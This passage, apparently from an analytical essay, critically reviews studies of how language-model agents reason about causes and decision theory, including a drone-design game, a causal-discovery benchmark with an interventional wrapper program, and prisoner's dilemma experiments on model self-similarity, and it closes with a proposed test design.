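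The grades probably understate what the agents understood. The graders saw each agent's closing reflection and a summary of its actions, so an agent that worked out the mechanism but didn't write it down could lose points. In one of the three graded sessions that Chen and colleagues print, the grader noted that it had no description of the true mechanism to compare the answer with, but gave zero for causal reasoning anyway. If this happened often, some of the zeros don't measure the agents' causal reasoning.

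The designs are better evidence. In 9.7% of 504 sessions in the antenna family, the agent tried antenna armour of 5 or less and then submitted a design with 10 or more. One Claude Opus 4.5 agent got 70% survival at 5 and still went back to 10. In 74.4% of sessions, the agent tried at most two values for some component. Chen and colleagues count this as a failure to explore, but it may be good practice, since a careful experimenter varies one component and holds the others fixed.

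Understanding seemed to protect agents from trusting lucky results. Among designs that survived 75–85% of the time in the experiments, those from agents that met all three causal criteria did 3.0 points better in the final test, while the others did 4.5 points worse.

### Asking a model about interventions

Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, argue that more training of the usual kind can't fix such failures. They use Corr2Cause, a benchmark in which a model reads which variables are correlated and which are independent, then decides whether a causal claim follows. GPT-4's F1 score was 29.1 out of 100. F1 combines the share of true claims that a model accepts with the share of its accepted claims that are true.

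According to Roy and Parbhoo, fine-tuning, training on preferences and giving examples in the prompt all produce a predictor that scores an answer by its similarity to earlier examples. Two problems can differ in a few words and need opposite answers. Their theorem limits how far apart the scores can be:

difference in score ≤ Bκ√(2δ)

Here δ measures the difference between the two internal representations, κ caps their size, and B caps how strongly the predictor can weight any feature. For the hardest pairs of problems with *n* variables, δ shrinks in proportion to 1/n², so the limit shrinks in proportion to 1/n. Going from 6 variables to 24 divides the limit by four.

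The theorem is much narrower than the claim that language models cannot discover causes:

- It covers only networks whose internal features barely change during training, which need not be true of real fine-tuning.
- It limits the size of the difference and not its direction, so a predictor could still rank every pair correctly by a small margin.
- The proof drops a term that is zero only if the two representations have the same length. Two representations that point in the same direction but differ in length have δ = 0, and a predictor can still tell them apart.

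The proposed remedy leaves the model as it is and puts a program around it. The program, called A-CBO, works like this:

1. The model proposes eight causal diagrams that might fit the stated correlations, and the program gives them equal probability.
2. The program finds the question that best separates the diagrams, always of the form "Would this variable change if someone set that one?"
3. The model answers three times, and the program takes the majority answer.
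4. The program multiplies a diagram's probability by 0.9 if it predicted the answer and by 0.1 if it didn't, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until one diagram is clearly ahead, for at most 20 rounds.

This raised the Corr2Cause scores of every model in the comparison:

| Model | Asked directly | With the program |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 26.8 | 72.6 |
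| Gemma-3-12B | 27.4 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 30.1 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 32.8 | 92.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | 34.2 | 93.2 |

A LLaMA-7B model fine-tuned on about 200,000 examples scored 92.0. Roy and Parbhoo didn't test the GPT-5, Claude or Gemini models, or anything newer than GLM-5.1.

They also prove that the program finds the right diagram quickly, but the guarantee is weak at the settings they used. With eight diagrams and an error rate of 10%, their formula gives one round and a success probability of at least 1 − 8 × 0.1 = 20%. In practice, most models needed 8 to 12 rounds. The proof also assumes that the right diagram is among the eight and that the model's errors are independent, although a model that misunderstands a question will probably get it wrong each time.

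A second benchmark has problems with 7 to 24 variables. The accuracy of a fine-tuned RoBERTa model fell from 69.7% on the smallest problems to 35.1% on the largest, while that of GLM-5.1 with the program fell from 91.4% to 79.8%. Roy and Parbhoo see this as confirmation of their theorem. But the correct answer to every test question is "no", so a model that always answered "no" would score 100%. In the full dataset, the share of "yes" answers rises from 16% at 7 variables to 46% at 18 or more. A model that had learned only these shares would also answer "yes" more often on larger problems, and so score lower on this test. RoBERTa is also a small model, with 355 million parameters. A fairer comparison is between GLM-5.1 with the program, which scored 83.2%, and GLM-5.1 without it, which scored 62.4%.

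The larger problem is that no interventions take place. If A causes B and B causes C, the three variables can have the same correlations as when B causes both A and C. Setting A would change C only in the first case. A model given only the correlations can't determine which case holds, and asking it what would happen if someone set A gives it no new information. Roy and Parbhoo wrongly say that the two cases can be told apart from correlations. Their program may help a model reason through what the correlations imply. An agent in the drone game can learn more, because the simulator returns a result the agent didn't already have.

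### Stated views on Newcomb-like problems

In 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues also questioned language models about decision theory directly, using a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems. The dataset separates capability questions, whose answers all sides accept, from attitude questions, on which decision theorists disagree. For instance, asking what EDT recommends in Newcomb's problem tests capability, while asking what the player should do tests attitude.

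Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, credit that work with first showing that more capable models have attitudes more favourable to EDT. They add that Anthropic found the same trend in its 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7. More capable models also tend to be newer and to have different training data, so this correlation may itself be confounded and doesn't show that capability produces the attitude.

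Kundu and colleagues tested choices instead of opinions by having nine models play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100%, and sampled ten decisions at each level.

Without this information, every model except GPT-4o nearly always defected. Six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 70% of cases at 80% similarity, but never at 100%. GPT-4o mixed its choices throughout.

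The models' written reasoning partly matches the two decision theories. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player's choice as fixed and defected because defecting is better whatever the other player does, as CDT recommends. Other models treated the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same choice, as an evidential agent would. Most said they were pursuing their own interest, and few mentioned both players' welfare.

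An evidential agent's best choice depends on both the score and what the agent assumes about the other player. Suppose both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and a lone defector gets 5 while the other player gets 0. If the other player makes the same choice with probability *q* and the opposite choice otherwise, cooperating is worth 3*q* and defecting is worth *q* + 5(1 − *q*), so cooperating is better when *q* is above 71%. If the other player instead matches cooperation with probability *q* but always matches defection, defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when *q* is above 33%. Most of the models that considered the question made the second assumption, and a few made the first.

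Kundu and colleagues also replaced the abstract score with one based on how similarly two models had answered existing benchmarks on subjects such as moral dilemmas, science and personality. The choice of benchmark barely affected cooperation. Gemini and Claude responded even to random scores, and three models cooperated when told only that a score existed but was unavailable. These models were acting on a correlation without checking that it applied to their choice. An evidential agent with accurate beliefs defects if the other player's decision is unrelated to the score.

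### Whether stated views predict action on confounded data

These experiments do not show that a model's view of Newcomb's problem predicts how it handles confounded records. Chen and colleagues compared models' scores in the drone game with their scores on benchmarks for reasoning, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. Most of the correlations were below 0.35, and none of the benchmarks covered decision theory.

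There is also little reason to expect a close link between an agent's choice in Newcomb's problem and its performance in the drone game. In the antenna scenario, EDT and CDT both recommend leaving the antenna unprotected, because the weather doesn't influence the agent's choice of armour. An agent can therefore design a good drone or misread the flight records whether it would take one box or both. The failures in the drone game are mistakes about what causes what, and they lead to bad choices under either theory.

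A test that separates these mistakes from differences in decision theory could use the hospital's table twice, changing only the labels: once with severity on arrival, when the agent should treat, and once with later blood pressure and no confounder, when it should not. A third task would be Newcomb's problem, with records of how well the predictor did against copies of the same model. Four ways of choosing then give four different patterns:

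| Way of choosing | Severity on arrival | Blood pressure afterwards | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the overall figures | Withhold | Withhold | One box |
| Always compare within rows | Treat | Treat | Both boxes |
| EDT with accurate beliefs | Treat | Withhold | One box |
| CDT with accurate beliefs | Treat | Withhold | Both boxes |

The hospital tasks test whether an agent can tell where a correlation comes from. Among agents that can, Newcomb's problem then distinguishes those that follow EDT from those that follow CDT. Without the hospital tasks, an agent that takes one box because it always follows the overall figures would look like an agent that takes one box because it reasons by EDT.

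The experimenter should record what the agent recommends when asked and, in a separate session, what it does when its choice determines the result. For the hospital, a simulator can draw new patients and apply the agent's decision. For Newcomb's problem, the experimenter can run a copy of the agent on the same question beforehand and fill the box according to the copy's answer. This prediction is less accurate when the agent's answers vary between runs. If the agent takes one box in 90% of runs, it and its copy will agree 82% of the time.

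The stories should also be unfamiliar, because language models are trained on many discussions of Simpson's paradox and Newcomb's problem and could repeat a well-known answer. With 100 reworded versions of each task, the standard error of the rate of any choice would be at most five percentage points, which is small enough to detect a large gap between what an agent recommends and what it does.
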